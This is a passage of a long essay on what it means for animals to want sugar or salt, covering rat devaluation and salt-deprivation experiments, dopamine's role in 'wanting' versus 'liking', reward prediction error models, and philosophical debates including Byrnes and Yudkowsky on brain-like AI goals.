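The dispute is hard to settle partly because the main evidence on each side depends on the point in dispute. Merker relies on behaviour that people normally take as a sign of feeling, and his critics reply that a brainstem could produce it without any feeling. The critics rely heavily on what people with damaged brains say they can no longer see or feel. But speech needs the cortex too, so if the brainstem felt something by itself, the person could not report it. The critics' theory is better supported for adults who can speak, but neither side has a test the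 other would accept for a child who never had much cortex.

Even if Merker is right about the children, his argument does not extend easily to decerebrate rats. Hydranencephaly usually spares the upper brainstem. In the rats, the surgeon's cut runs close to this region and separates it from the hypothalamus, which monitors many of the body's needs. The rats also show little of the coordination that Merker considers important, since a hungry one does not turn towards food. Someone could therefore accept his theory and believe that the children enjoy things, but still doubt that the rat feels any desire for the sugar it swallows.

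## Whole rats that work for sugar or salt

A rat with an intact forebrain will cross a cage and press a lever to get sugar, which no decerebrate rat does. Lever pressing passes Rolls's test for motivated behaviour, but the test doesn't distinguish a rat that represents the sugar it is about to get from one that has a habit triggered by seeing the lever.

### Two criteria for an intentional action

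The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to tell such a habit from a want in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They argued that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that outcome. The belief and desire must also combine rationally. A rat that wants sugar and believes that pressing a lever brings sugar should press, and it should press less if it loses either the belief or the desire. These criteria nearly turn the guidance sense of wanting into a laboratory test.

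An experimenter can test for the belief by changing what the action causes. On an omission schedule, food arrives only if the animal refrains from doing something. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food and pecked at the signal when it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The signal no longer came before food, so it lost its attraction and the bird stopped pecking. This brought the food back, so the signal became attractive again and the bird resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

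The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that approaching brings food, because it still sometimes gets food. For example, chicks in an experiment by Wayne Hershberger kept approaching a food bowl although they got food only about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't explain the pigeon's cycle. The bird went back to pecking after a run of trials in which it had got food by not pecking. If it had been acting on a belief about what pecking causes, those trials should have taught it to leave the signal alone.

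Allen and Bekoff also objected that no single experiment can prove or refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because anyone can save the claim by changing some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and present their criteria as a practical guide. They think the greater danger is that nobody ever gives up an intentional explanation. If people will apply one even to a sunflower turning towards the light, someone has to specify what evidence would count against such an explanation.

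Allen and Bekoff wanted to give more weight to an animal's evolutionary history. Heyes and Dickinson answer that evolution makes behaviour look rational in an animal's natural surroundings, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour. To find out whether the animal itself is reasoning from a belief and a desire, we have to put it where the usual connections between events no longer hold. Adler did the same with bacteria when he separated galactose from nourishment.

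### Making the sugar unattractive

Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested for the desire in a 1981 experiment, the first to show that outcome devaluation affects lever pressing. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, some rats ate pellets and were injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings they ate far fewer pellets. Other rats got the same pellets and injections, but at separate times, so they had no reason to connect the two.

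In the final test, all the rats could press the lever, but pressing it did nothing. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others. Because no pellets arrived, they couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now had nasty results. Habit alone would have made both groups press equally, since the lever looked the same to both and had rewarded both equally. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are now bad.

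In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues had rats push a pole one way for one food and the other way for another. After the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. Dislike of the pole could not explain this result, because both movements involved the same pole. The experiment therefore addresses the objection that the lever had repelled the rats by reminding them of the pellets, without their having any belief about pressing.

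Neuroscientists now often test for the belief and the desire in the same animals. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, rats learned to press a lever and push a tilting bar. The experimenters first devalued the outcome of one action and let the rats choose between the two actions. They later retrained the rats, weakened the connection between one action and its outcome, and gave them the choice again. Offering a choice helps rule out sluggishness, because a sluggish rat would do less of both.

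The result of a devaluation test can depend on the amount of prior training. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets, but not in rats that had earned 500. This became the standard evidence that long practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. The effect is less reliable than textbooks once suggested. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in 1985 that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), by Sanne de Wit and colleagues, reported five experiments in which longer training did not produce habits in people.

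Conditions other than practice matter too. Andrew Nelson and Simon Killcross found that rats given amphetamine beforehand became insensitive to devaluation after only a little training. Of two rats pressing identical levers, then, one may be acting on what it expects to get and the other out of habit. Even a long record of a rat's training doesn't reliably show which it is doing, so someone has to devalue the sugar and check whether the rat presses less.

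### Seeking sugar without enjoying it more

Devaluation made the pellets less pleasant and the rats less willing to work for them, as we would expect if animals seek things because they enjoy them. But Berridge and his colleagues found that rats can stop seeking food and still enjoy it. In some experiments, they used a toxin to destroy neurons that release dopamine. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, this can stop rats eating entirely, so that they would starve even with food beside them. Yet if someone puts sugar in their mouths, they lick and swallow as positively as healthy rats do in the taste reactivity test.

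Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed such work in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* and added a new study of what rats can still do after losing their dopamine. They conclude that animals do not need dopamine to enjoy a taste or to learn to enjoy a new one. They argue that dopamine gives "incentive salience", the pull that Berridge also calls "wanting", to rewards and the cues for them.

Increasing dopamine has roughly the opposite effect. In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mutant mice whose neurons clear dopamine slowly, leaving more of it between the cells. These mice ran more readily to a sweet reward than ordinary mice did, but showed no more "liking" reactions to a sweet taste. Amphetamine also raises dopamine, and *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* discusses experiments in which the drug changed how strongly a cue for sugar attracted rats.

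Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus with an electrode can also increase seeking without increasing enjoyment. Elliot Valenstein and Berridge found that this made rats eat more than four times as much, but the rats did not react more positively to sugar in the mouth and, if anything, showed more signs of disgust. Some researchers had proposed that the electrode made food taste better, and someone who measured only how much the rats ate would probably have reached the same conclusion.

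Damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala can separate the two in another way. A salt-deprived rat normally seeks out a strong salt solution that it would otherwise find disgusting, and reacts to the taste with "liking". After the damage, a salt-deprived rat no longer seeks the solution and doesn't swallow more of it even when it runs into the mouth, but its facial reactions still change from disgust to "liking".

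There is therefore strong evidence that "wanting" and "liking" depend on partly different brain processes, but it is less certain that "wanting" always requires dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that dopamine strongly affects, did not reduce rats' appetite for salt, although it did affect how much water they drank. This suggests that dopamine in this region may be necessary for some motives and not others.

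Berridge's "wanting" is also narrower than the desire in Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, because a cue can attract an animal that has no belief about what approaching the cue will achieve. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats knowledge of what predicts a reward as a third component, separate from "liking" and "wanting". The pigeon that lost its food by pecking shows that a cue's attraction can even keep an animal from getting the reward.

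### A cue for salt that changes overnight

The psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a cue's attraction depends on the body's present state as well as on past rewards. Berridge explains that a cue for food, for example, attracts a hungry animal much more than a full one. If only past rewards mattered, an animal should never be drawn to a cue that had always come before something nasty. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested Toates's idea with a taste that rats normally find disgusting.

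Researchers implanted a tube in the mouth of each of 12 rats. In training, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, ran into the rat's mouth. Another lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, followed by a sugar solution. A third lever was followed by nothing. The rats did not have to press any of the levers. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared.

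After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the experimenters gave the rats two drugs that cause the body to lose salt and imitate the hormonal signals of a shortage. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the levers came out again, but no solution followed, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. One went to the right place before the lever came out. The rats pushed the salt lever down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever stayed about the same, and they still ignored the third lever. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, over 80% of the rats also licked their lips or paws, as they would for a pleasant taste.

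Later that day, the researchers ran the strong salt solution into the rats' mouths and confirmed that they now reacted positively to it. Given free access to a weaker salt solution overnight, the rats drank about 21 millilitres, compared with less than 3 in their normal state. Five days after the test, with their salt levels back to normal, the lever had partly become repulsive again. They had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test, when they had reacted positively to it.

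Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a simplified equation:

Ṽ(sₜ) = (rₜ + log κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here Ṽ(sₜ) is the attraction of the cue when the rat meets it, and rₜ is the value the rat has learned for it. κ is the effect of the present state of the body and brain. The last term is the value of what the rat expects afterwards, and γ gives less weight to later events. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose this value is −2 and the rat expects nothing afterwards. If a shortage of salt raises κ to 55, whose natural logarithm is about 4, the cue's value becomes +2. Multiplying −2 by κ would instead have made the cue more repulsive.

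The equation shows how a bad cue could become a good one without new learning, but it doesn't explain why κ should rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever. Robinson and Berridge's verbal explanation accounts for more of this difference. They propose that the rats remembered which taste each lever signalled, and that the brain gave this remembered taste a new value to suit the body's need. If so, something in the rat represented that a salty taste was coming. The fly's sugar reflex and the behaviour of the bacterium and the decerebrate rat can be explained without such a state.

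A second experiment used 21 other rats to see which brain areas were involved. Neurons make more of a protein called Fos after they have been active. Fos rose most in the nucleus accumbens, and it rose more in salt-deprived rats that saw the salt lever than in rats that were only deprived. The groups were small, but the result fits the idea that the cue and the need act together.

By Heyes and Dickinson's standard, the experiment still does not show that the rats wanted salt. Touching the lever had never produced salt, and gnawing it would not produce any either. Like the pigeon, the rats approached a signal whether or not approaching it helped. In the wild, this tendency would often help, because signals of food tend to be near food. Robinson and Berridge mention Kenyan elephants that had eaten salty rock in a volcanic cave and reportedly later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back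 to the cave.

### When a rat has to learn what hunger is good for

The salt lever became attractive quickly, but a rat that becomes hungry often doesn't start working harder for food at once. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reviews experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats favoured the action that had produced the liquid only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

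The same is true of changes in hunger. Rats that learned to press a lever when well fed do not immediately press more when hungry, and rats that learned when hungry do not immediately press less when full. They adjust after eating the food in the new state. Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine call this incentive learning, because the rat has to learn from experience how good the food is in each state.

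Heyes and Dickinson use the change from hunger to thirst to show how their own test could mislead. An experimenter who assumed that thirst automatically increases a rat's desire for sugar solution would see no change in its pressing and conclude that the pressing was not intentional. But the thirst would not yet have changed the desire. This caution is reasonable, but it makes the criteria harder to fail, because a defender of intentional explanations can blame a negative result on a desire that the experimenter failed to change.

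Incentive learning seems to be necessary even when the food has made the rat ill. Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1991 that rats made ill by a food worked less for it only after they had come into contact with it again. Adams and Dickinson's rats had tasted the pellets again after first becoming ill, because the pellets were paired with illness several times.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He already had the aversion when he set out, but it didn't affect his plan until he came near the fruit.

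Rats may also behave inconsistently within a single trip to get food. In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a flap to reach the food. Some had learned to do this when hungry and had never eaten the food when full. When they were full, they still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had learned when full pressed slowly when hungry but opened the flap often. An observer would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which group wanted the food more, depending on whether they watched only the lever or only the flap.

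### Why salt was different

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has tried to explain why rats understood their need for salt at once but not their thirst. He proposes that the parts of the brain that learn from experience estimate how good a course of action is overall and also make specific predictions about the body, such as that salt is about to reach the tongue. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive these specific predictions and respond according to what the body needs.

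On this account, the salt lever led the rat to predict that salt was coming, both before and after the injections. The rat's innate circuits gave that prediction a negative value while the rat had enough salt and a positive value when it was short of salt. The rat therefore did not have to learn anything about being short of salt.

Byrnes suggests that the specific predictions fade quickly if there is a delay, a distraction or another step before the outcome, whereas the general estimate can survive many steps. His example is a person whose crush will agree to a date once that person has a job. Two months later, the thought of the date still gets them to spell-check a cover letter, but it no longer makes their heart race. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the solution arrived as the lever withdrew. In the experiments on hunger and thirst, the rat had to press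 the lever, walk to the food and open a flap. Byrnes argues that with those steps before the food, only the general estimate could influence the pressing, and the rat had learned that estimate when it was hungry, not thirsty.

Balleine's result with the flap fits this account well. The rat learned both to open the flap and to press the lever for food, but opening the flap is the last step before eating. The smell of food behind the flap might have caused the difference instead. According to Byrnes, a more systematic study in 1995 found that incentive learning had only a slight effect on actions with almost immediate results, and a larger effect on actions whose results came later.

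Robinson and Berridge explain the contrast differently. They think the crucial feature of their experiment was a distinctive cue that could itself become attractive. In their view, rats fail to adjust mainly when they choose an action by remembering how good its results were before. Byrnes doubts that the distinction between learning about cues and learning about actions matters as much to the rat's brain as it does to experimenters.

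These explanations are hard to tell apart with an ordinary lever, because a rat can treat the lever both as something to press and as a signal. Robinson and Berridge mention that salt-deprived rats press more on a lever they associate with salt, and that both kinds of learning may contribute. The pole that Dickinson and colleagues used would allow a better test. Pushing it left could instantly squirt strong salt solution into the rat's mouth, and pushing it right could squirt in sugar solution. On Byrnes's account, a rat that became short of salt for the first time would immediately push left more often. If the rat were responding to an attractive cue instead, the pole would be equally attractive whichever way the rat pushed it, and the rat should not favour the left until it had tasted the salt again. For now, Byrnes's account fits the timing better, but he offers it as a hypothesis and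 does not try to rule out its rivals.

### Whether hunger is a desire

In *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Butlin uses incentive learning to argue that desires are distinct from basic drives, such as the drive for food, because experiments show that they influence action in different ways. A rat that is hungry for the first time since learning to use a lever has the drive at full strength, but works no harder for the pellets. Once it has eaten them while hungry, it desires them more strongly and presses more. It is therefore natural to treat the hunger and the desire as different states.

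The flap experiment strengthens this argument. The full rats kept working for food they were no longer hungry for, and the hungry rats did not yet work hard for food even though they were hungry. If hunger were the desire that guides lever pressing, neither result should have occurred. Butlin sees his theory's sharp separation of desires from drives as an advantage over Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to reward and learning.

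Matthen (2023), in *Hunger, Homeostasis, and Desire*, takes the opposite view and calls hunger "a pure underived desire to eat". He argues this partly because hunger feels like a desire, and partly because a desire suits hunger's function, which is to get the mind to act before the body's energy runs low. The body can adjust many things automatically, but it can't find food without the mind. Matthen compares this with temperature, which the body partly controls by itself, though a person can also put on a coat or open a window.

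Matthen could say that the newly hungry rat already desires to eat but has not learned how well these pellets satisfy that desire. This would explain why it opens the flap, since food is then very close. But the rat has eaten the pellets before and knows how to get them. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, it should press more if it desires to eat and believes that pressing will bring food. Butlin therefore has the better argument about desire in the guidance sense. His argument does not refute Matthen's point about feeling, because a hungry animal might feel a strong desire to eat that does not yet influence everything it does to get food.

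### What the genome was "trying" to do

The salt experiment also led to an argument about who or what had the goal. Byrnes first wrote about the experiment in 2020, in an essay on how programmers might make sure that an AI system pursues the goal they intend. He observed that seeking salt helps a rat that is short of it, and wrote that the genome was "trying" to install this goal in the rat's brain. These rats apparently did have the goal, even though they had never been short of salt before.

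Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, replied that this was technically false in a way people should not forget. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and it produced rats with complicated machinery that makes certain imagined situations attractive. A rat may never have been in these situations, but they resemble ones its ancestors faced. Rats do not care about leaving copies of their genes, or even have a concept of doing so.

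Yudkowsky also warned that empathy makes the rat's goal look simpler than it is. We can imagine craving salt because we share much of the machinery that produces the craving. Since our own brains supply most of the detail, "it wants salt" seems like a complete description. We may then imagine that evolution only had to add one simple rule about salt, as a programmer might add a line of code. In his view, natural selection produced a bizarre result that was far more complicated than the standard it had applied.

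Byrnes answered that Yudkowsky was comparing evolution with the process that trains an AI system, and the whole brain with the resulting system, whereas he himself had in mind an individual rat, in which innate circuits guide another part of the brain that learns during the rat's life. In his comparison, the programmers of a future AI system would take the place of the genome, because they would write the part that guides the learning. He said that "trying" was a metaphor but sometimes helpful, as when a biologist says that a gene is trying to do one step in building a white blood cell. He also conceded that he should have written that the genome was trying to install the goal in the part of the brain that learns, not in the brain as a whole.

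Byrnes uses "trying" to make a claim about function. Selection kept certain genes because they helped build circuits that led ancestral rats to salt, and Yudkowsky can accept this. A genome doesn't represent a rat eating salt, or choose another way of building the brain if the usual one fails, so it isn't trying to do anything in the guidance sense. The metaphor is harmless as long as nobody infers from it that the rat received the goal the genome was supposedly trying to give it.

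Yudkowsky did not mention the evidence on incentive learning, but it supports his warning about that inference. If evolution had given rats a simple goal of meeting the body's present needs, a thirsty rat should have worked harder for sugar solution without having to drink it first. Even the appetite for salt is less simple than it looks. A researcher who commented on Byrnes's essay pointed out that salt-deprived rats come to like a very salty solution but still prefer a moderately salty one, though each mouthful of the stronger solution contains more salt. He and his colleagues could not explain this preference with a single signal of the body's need for salt, but could explain it by assuming that several systems regulate salt at once.

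## The circuit that turns sweetness into reward

A sweet taste triggers licking and swallowing, and it also changes how an animal later responds to whatever preceded the taste. For example, a rat soon approaches a lever that has signalled sugar. Neuroscientists and AI researchers explain this kind of learning with the reward prediction error, the difference between how good an outcome was and how good the learner expected it to be.

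### How a cue comes to predict sugar

The error at any moment is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the present situation and s′ is the next one. The reward that arrives now is r, V is the learner's estimate of the total reward from a situation onwards, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The learner then corrects its estimate by part of the error, and the learning rate α determines how large a part:

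new V(s) = V(s) + αδ

Suppose that a mouse hears a tone and then gets a drop of sugar, which counts as a reward of 1. The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, gives later rewards full weight, so γ is 1, and uses learning rates of 0.1 and 0.4. At the faster rate, the first two trials go like this:

| Trial | Moment | r | V(s′) | V(s) | δ | New V(s) |
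| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Sugar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Tone | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Sugar | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

On the first trial, the mouse does not yet expect anything good to follow the tone, so the tone changes nothing and the sugar is a complete surprise. On the second trial, the tone leads to a moment that now has a value of 0.4, so the tone gains some value before the sugar arrives. After many trials, the values of the tone and that moment are both close to 1, and the sugar no longer produces an error. The tone still produces one if the mouse can't tell when it will sound. If the sugar then fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the value of the moment before it falls.

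According to Dayan, there is substantial evidence that brief bursts from some dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal this error. The theory also predicts that the error will move gradually backwards from the sugar to the tone during training, which experimenters found hard to observe until recently. The same signal can train choices by making an action more likely when what follows it is better than expected.

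An innate circuit scores the sugar and supplies r, which is 1 on the first trial and still 1 on the hundredth. The learner stores V, which changes across trials. The scoring circuit needs no information about tones, and the learner doesn't need its own sugar detector. V(tone) is also only a number, which can indicate that something good is coming but not that it is sugar. If sugar became nauseating, a learner with only these numbers would respond to the tone as before until it encountered the sugar again, much like a rat that presses a lever out of habit. So neither the score nor the stored value amounts to wanting sugar in the guidance sense.

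### Where a sweet taste becomes attractive

A decerebrate rat licks at sugar, so the brainstem can produce some response to sweetness by itself. In an intact animal, much of the attraction depends on the amygdala. Work in Charles Zuker's laboratory at Columbia University had shown that sweet and bitter tastes activate separate areas of the taste cortex. In *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018), in the same laboratory, traced the connections from these areas to the amygdala in mice. The sweet area connects mainly to the front of the basolateral amygdala, and the bitter area mainly to the central amygdala.

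When the researchers used light to activate the sweet connections each time a mouse licked plain water, the mouse licked much more. Activating the bitter connections made mice lick less, even when the drink was sweet.

The researchers then silenced the amygdala with a drug. The mice lost most of their preference for a sweetener and aversion to quinine, but they could still tell the two apart. Before the drug, thirsty mice had learned to lick for bitter tastes and hold back for sweet ones, the opposite of what an untrained mouse does. They were right more than 90% of the time, and silencing the amygdala did not change this. In a second test, mice chose a side to report whether a drop was sweet, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment. They still chose correctly with the basolateral amygdala silenced, although Wang and colleagues tested only four mice this way.

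The treatment mostly removed the attraction of sweetness but not motivation in general, since these mice still worked for water. Wang and colleagues think the brainstem probably produced the small attraction that remained, as it does in decerebrate animals.

The pathway that makes sweetness attractive may begin in the brainstem, but it extends beyond it. The review *Neuroscience of taste* describes a group of cells in the mouse's parabrachial nucleus, a taste relay in the brainstem, that encode positive value and pass sweet signals on to the thalamus. *A bottom-up reward pathway mediated by somatostatin neurons* (2022) notes that other cells in this nucleus respond to unpleasant tastes, and treats where the brain first separates good tastes from bad ones as an open question. Jin and colleagues found that the forebrain also sends signals back to the brainstem's sweet-responsive cells, so the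 pathway forms a loop.

*From perception to valence* (2025) reports a similar separation in flies between recognising sweetness and being attracted to it. Silencing a pair of neurons named "fox" stopped flies from eating more when experimenters activated their sweet-sensing neurons, yet the flies could still distinguish sugar from plain agar. The evidence is weaker than in the mice, because the flies showed they could tell the difference by preferring the sugar, and a fly that had lost all attraction to sugar should not have preferred it.

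The experiments on the amygdala measured how much mice licked, not how much they learned. To test whether the amygdala helps supply r, an experimenter could silence it with a drug, play a tone before each drop of sweetener, and play the tone again after the drug wore off. If the mouse then ignored the tone, the sweetener had probably not acted as a reward while the amygdala was silent.

### Sweetness or calories

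Sugar affects the gut as well as the tongue, so a mouse that learns to prefer it may not be learning about sweetness. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mutant mice that lack part of the machinery for tasting sweetness. These mice still came to prefer sucrose solutions, a preference that de Araujo and colleagues attributed purely to the calories. Drinking sucrose also released dopamine in the ventral striatum, the forebrain region that contains the nucleus accumbens.

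*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a similar test. Sweet-blind mice got sucrose on one side of a cage one day and sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, on the other side the next, in alternation. Two groups later showed preferences of 70% and 79% for the side where the sucrose had been. Sweet-blind mice that had also lost one type of neuron in the hypothalamus showed no preference.

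Calories alone can't explain this preference. Glucose and fructose supply about the same energy, yet *Dietary sugars* reports that sweet-blind mice learned to prefer glucose but not fructose. Perhaps the body detects glucose in particular, either when the gut absorbs it or when cells use it as fuel.

Zhang, Han, de Araujo and colleagues (2018), in *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, tested these possibilities with MDG, a molecule that activates the gut's glucose transporters but that the body can't use for energy. During training, hungry mice licked two flavoured drinks, and a pump delivered glucose into their stomachs when they licked one and MDG when they licked the other. Six mice gave the glucose flavour 43% of their licks before training and 92% afterwards, when the pump was off. After the experimenters swapped the pairings, the mice gradually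 changed their preference. Glucose infused into the vein that runs from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine in the striatum, but MDG did not. The researchers conclude that glucose is so rewarding because the body uses it as fuel.

But MDG is rewarding too. According to the review *Learning of food preferences* (2021), mice in an experiment by Tan and colleagues at first drank similar amounts of a glucose solution and a calorie-free sweetener, but strongly preferred the glucose within 48 hours. When the experimenters offered MDG instead of glucose, the mice developed a similar preference for it over the sweetener, although it gave them no energy. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result. Mice prefer MDG to sweetener and glucose to MDG, so absorbing a glucose-like molecule seems to have some effect, and burning it seems to add to that effect.

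Signals from the gut take a different path from signals from the tongue. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that silencing either the nerve cells that carry the gut's signal to the brainstem or the brainstem cells that receive it stopped mice from learning to prefer sugar to sweetener, but left their innate attraction to sweetness intact. Saying that a mouse "wants sugar" therefore hides a change in its behavior. We can predict its first choice between the two drinks well by assuming it wants sweetness, and its choice two days later by assuming it wants glucose.

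### "Liking" as an early estimate

Dayan proposes a reason for having both responses. Digestion is slow, so by the time the gut detects that a food was nourishing, the animal has done many other things, and it is hard to tell which action led to the nourishment. A sweet taste is usually good evidence of nourishment and is available at once. He suggests that "liking" is an early estimate of a food's long-run value, which later information can cancel.

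His model adds a term to the error:

δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

φ is the estimate based on taste, and r now stands for nourishment. Only changes in φ enter the equation. Suppose that φ rises from 0 to 2 when a very sweet but worthless food reaches the tongue. The error is 2, so with a learning rate of 0.4, the moment before the taste immediately gains 0.8 in value. When φ later falls back to 0 and no nourishment has arrived, the error is −2. Over repeated meals, this loss spreads back to the earlier moments until it cancels the original gain.

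Dayan simulated three flavours. The first was very sweet but not nourishing, and it became attractive quickly and then lost all its value. The second was nourishing but not sweet, and it gained value slowly and ended up the most valuable. The third was moderately sweet and moderately nourishing, and the model learned its correct value quickly. These are predictions, because Dayan knows of no experiment that has compared three such flavours. He cites one result in the model's favour, that sucralose and sucrose released equal amounts of dopamine in the ventral striatum of rats or mice, as they should if taste alone can produce an early error. Fructose fits the model less well, because it can taste sweeter than glucose and is useful to the body but apparently produces no strong signal after swallowing. The prediction that a calorie-free sweetener will end up with no value also looks doubtful,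 because many people drink diet cola for years, though they may do so for the caffeine or because they usually have it with food.

If Dayan is right, we have some reason to say that the sweetness score represents nourishment, because it serves as a forecast that a later signal can show to be wrong. Nothing in *E. coli* corrects its response to a useless chemical in this way. But in the simulations the correction changes V, not φ, so the learner stops being misled by sweetener while the score still wrongly forecasts nourishment every time.

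### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes assigns the scoring and the learning to different parts of the brain. In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), a chapter of his introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, he calls more than 90% of the brain's volume the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are random and useless early in life and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, which is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn in this way. The genome specifies many of its particular responses, such as getting goosebumps when cold, so Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that lists which forms each state requires. It also sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem.

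This division explains why taste signals go to both the cortex and the brainstem. The genome can't attach an innate response to a particular cell in the cortex, because what that cell learns to respond to depends on the animal's experience. The Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own sensory circuits. It has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or soy sauce, so an explicit goal like getting out of debt must come from the two subsystems working together.

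Zuker's results fit awkwardly with this map. He told Scientific American, in *A Matter of Taste*, that the taste circuit through the amygdala is "hardwired", whereas Byrnes puts the amygdala in the part of the brain that learns from scratch. Byrnes could reply that an adult mouse's amygdala has already learned from the brainstem's responses that sweet things are good. Researchers could test this in sweet-blind mice. If activating the connections from their sweet cortex to the amygdala made plain water attractive, the link would not depend on having tasted anything sweet.

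In 2025, someone asked Byrnes how the brainstem can supervise a much larger and cleverer cortex. He replied that neither subsystem is a self-contained agent with goals, and that people should not talk as if either were. If we did, he conceded, we would presumably say that the Steering Subsystem "wants" people to eat more under certain conditions, and that a person who takes Ozempic subverts this "desire". He said the same of caffeine, melatonin and Adderall.

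The prediction error supports his main claim. A score leads an animal to seek sugar only if the animal also has a learner, and the learner needs the score to prefer one action to another. The whole animal seeks sugar because it has both. The Steering Subsystem may still "want" people to eat in the function sense, since selection shaped it to keep them fed, and in the regulation sense, since it increases hunger when energy runs low. Someone who takes Ozempic to lose weight has a goal of her own in the guidance sense, like the dieter with the watering mouth.

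The drug also shows how the metaphor can mislead. If a drug reduces the signals that produce hunger, it changes the Steering Subsystem's "desire" for food instead of frustrating it, whereas "subverts" suggests that the desire remains and the person defeats it. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports that semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic, targets neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a forebrain region that receives signals from the amygdala. In the same study, stimulating neurons associated with this region made mice that had already eaten keep eating sweets, according to Biocompare's *Research Reveals How the Brain Regulates Food Consumption*. We need to know which signals the drug changes to tell whether it opposes a "want" or removes it.

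### Whether a part of the brain can want anything

The neuroscientist Max Bennett (not the Jonathan Bennett who wrote about thermostats) and the philosopher Peter Hacker would approve of Byrnes's advice, for a more general reason. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accuse many neuroscientists of a mereological fallacy, ascribing to a part something that only the whole can have. We say that an animal wants food because it searches for food, reaches for it and protests if someone takes it away. An amygdala can't do any of these things. Bennett and Hacker conclude that "the amygdala wants sugar" is neither true nor false, because nobody has given the sentence a meaning. They accept that scientists can give a word a new technical sense, but object when scientists then draw conclusions that follow only from the old sense.

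Dennett replied in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). He agrees that people want things and that their brain parts don't in the full sense, a distinction he had drawn himself in 1969. But he thinks it is meaningful and useful to credit the parts with weaker versions of belief and desire. A theory can explain a clever person by many parts that each do a simpler job, and explain those by still simpler parts, until it reaches parts that a plain mechanism could replace. Explaining her by a part that is itself clever would explain nothing. Dennett also doubts that philosophers can discover what makes sense by reflecting on the rules for a word. People talk usefully about what a chess program wants without having consulted such rules first.

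In Zuker's experiment, silencing the amygdala reduces licking at sweetener but does not impair recognition of sweetness. This description is more accurate than saying that the cortex knows the drink is sweet and the amygdala wants it. That summary is easy to remember, but some of its implications are wrong. For instance, an amygdala that wanted sugar should do something different when the usual way of getting sugar fails, and there is no evidence that it does so by itself. Bennett and Hacker are right that the familiar words invite such conclusions, but they go too far in saying that the summary has no meaning, since we understand it well enough to test what it implies.

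### Schroeder's case for reward as desire

Timothy Schroeder's theory gives reward circuits a much larger role. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argues that to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward, meaning that the representation tends to produce the signal that drives reward learning. This doesn't require any thought about rewards.

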